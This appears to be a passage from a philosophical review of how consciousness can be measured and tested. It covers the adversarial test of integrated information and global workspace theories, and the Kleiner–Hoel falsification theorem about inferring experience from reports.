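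In *The measurement of consciousness*, Gamez (2014) sets out assumptions that let scientists study consciousness without first settling whether it acts on matter. He assumes that a normally functioning adult human brain is conscious at least some of the time, and that physically identical brains have identical experiences. He also assumes that reports and experiences are "functionally connected" during an experiment, meaning only that they are not statistically independent. Scientists can then treat their results as true given these assumptions.

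Gamez also assumes that volunteers in an experiment can report all of their conscious states. This is his most doubtful assumption, because theorists disagree about whether people have experiences they cannot report. If such experiences are common, the assumption could lead researchers to the wrong theory. A published comment on his paper, also called *The measurement of consciousness*, argues that identity theorists face this difficulty too, because even if experience is identical with some neural activity, the data may not show which activity it is.

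### Testing two theories on 256 people

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two leading theories that both fit within ordinary physics in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Together with defenders of each theory and neutral researchers, they agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as failure, before seeing the results. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*.

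Defenders of integrated information theory expect conscious experience to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, while defenders of global workspace theory expect the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to play an essential part by broadcasting information to the rest of the brain.

The trial included 256 people. Researchers recorded 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and watched for a few target images. The researchers used a third of the MRI and magnetoencephalography data to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

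| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Best at the back | Also at the front | In the electrode data, they could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% at the front. They could reliably detect which way a face was turned only at the back. |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pair of responses. |
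| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | The measure agreed in advance supported neither theory. A second, exploratory measure found brief links with the front. |

Ferrante and colleagues saw the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. They saw the lack of a response at the front when an image disappeared as the most direct challenge to global workspace theory. Weak signals probably don't explain that missing response, because the front had responded strongly when the same images appeared. The researchers declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, but argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements.

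Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem does not apply to this trial. Defenders of the two theories disagreed about which neurons would be active and when, so the data could have favoured one theory over the other. Neither side had to suppose that anything non-physical affects the brain.

The escape is only partial. Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the mathematical core of each theory from the claim that a particular part of the brain carries it out, and tested only the claims about the brain. They acknowledge that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the location and keeping the core. If theorists on both sides did this until their theories agreed about every event in the brain, no brain recording could show which theory was right without a further assumption about reports.

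The trial also relied on an assumption about experience, because participants pressed a button only for the targets and did not describe each face or say how long they saw it. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a surprise memory test to confirm that participants had been conscious of the images. *When philosophical nuance matters* argues more generally that if someone who is awake attends to a clear image, we can infer that she sees it, because we would see it in her place and her brain is similar to ours. This inference is reasonable for adult humans but less secure for other animals. That difference will matter more in the next stage, since Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same theories on monkeys and mice.

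### The same reports from a different machine

An earlier paper, *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020), identifies a different problem with testing theories by reports. It divides the data from an experiment into two parts. Researchers use prediction data, such as brain scans, to work out what a theory implies about someone's experience, and inference data, such as key presses, to infer what the person actually experienced. If the theory's prediction conflicts with the inference, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

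Suppose an artificial neural network with loops in its wiring reports seeing red, and integrated information theory implies that it does. Engineers can build a second network, without loops, that gives the same answers. The theory implies that a network without loops has no consciousness at all. Researchers who trust the reports will infer that both networks see red, so the theory and the reports conflict.

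Kleiner and Hoel generalise this into a theorem. Suppose a theory makes incompatible predictions for at least some different inner workings, and the inner workings can always change while the reports stay the same. Then either every inference from reports to experience is wrong, or the theory is already false.

Theorists could avoid this by defining experience in terms of what a system can report. Reports and predictions would then always agree by definition. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the reports completely determine the prediction data, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

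Ganesh's reply, *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), limits the theorem's reach by arguing that no such replacement systems exist for a broad class of theories that define consciousness by what a system does. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that theories about computation are vulnerable too. If a theory assigns different experiences to two programs that always give the same outputs, swapping one for the other produces a conflict.

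Another option is to trust reports only from humans. Kleiner and Hoel object that we would then have to disregard the behaviour of an animal in apparent pain. They add that researchers might be able to change a human brain by magnetic stimulation without changing the person's reports. But we don't have to choose between trusting every system and trusting only humans. We can tell that a loudspeaker's words are poor evidence of experience because we know how it works, and we might similarly learn when to trust an animal or a machine.

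The two theorems seem to conflict. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that the data cannot show which theory of consciousness is true, while Kleiner and Hoel conclude that reports could count against almost any theory. The conclusions differ because Kleiner and Hoel allow researchers to infer experience from reports. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) points out that people can agree that a theory is false only if they first settle on a method of inference. Once they have, closure does not prevent reports from counting against a theory.

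Kleiner and Hoel trace their problem partly to the assumption that a person's physical state alone determines all the data. They contrast this with temperature, which physicists can measure with a thermometer, independently of how they measure the motion of molecules. But a thermometer also responds to moving molecules, and its reading is as physical as a key press. Physicists trust it because they have checked it against other instruments and have a good theory of how it works. Consciousness researchers lack a comparable check on reports, but the example gives no reason to think such a check would have to be non-physical.

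### Whether Kleiner can reject Elitzur's argument and keep his own

Kleiner objects to Elitzur that people may only seem to be communicating about their experience. He calls his own argument "transcendental", meaning that it concerns what has to be true for an activity to be possible. He intends it to show that scientists who assume closure undermine their own work, whether or not closure is true.

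It is possible both that closure is true and that nobody ever learns anything about experience through the science of consciousness. Similarly, a historian who assumed that every document was a forgery could not do history. This gives her a reason not to work on that assumption, but it does not prove that any document is genuine.

Kleiner can avoid Elitzur's conclusion that closure is false only by taking seriously the possibility that people do not communicate about experience. If closure makes such communication impossible, anyone who is confident that it happens should conclude that closure is false. Most scientists who study consciousness are confident of this, and Kleiner presumably hopes that his own readers will understand what he means by "experience". So if his other premises were true, his argument against closure would be much stronger than he claims. But a physicalist can deny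 that closure prevents reports from depending on experience, and an epiphenomenalist can deny that communication requires this dependence.

Kleiner and Hartmann go further than the original argument and conclude that scientists must abandon closure in both theory and experiment. But even if their theorem applied to every theory, scientists could leave open whether the physical is closed. Kleiner's own mathematical framework does this by allowing models in which the physical is closed and models in which it is not, such as those in which consciousness affects quantum collapse.
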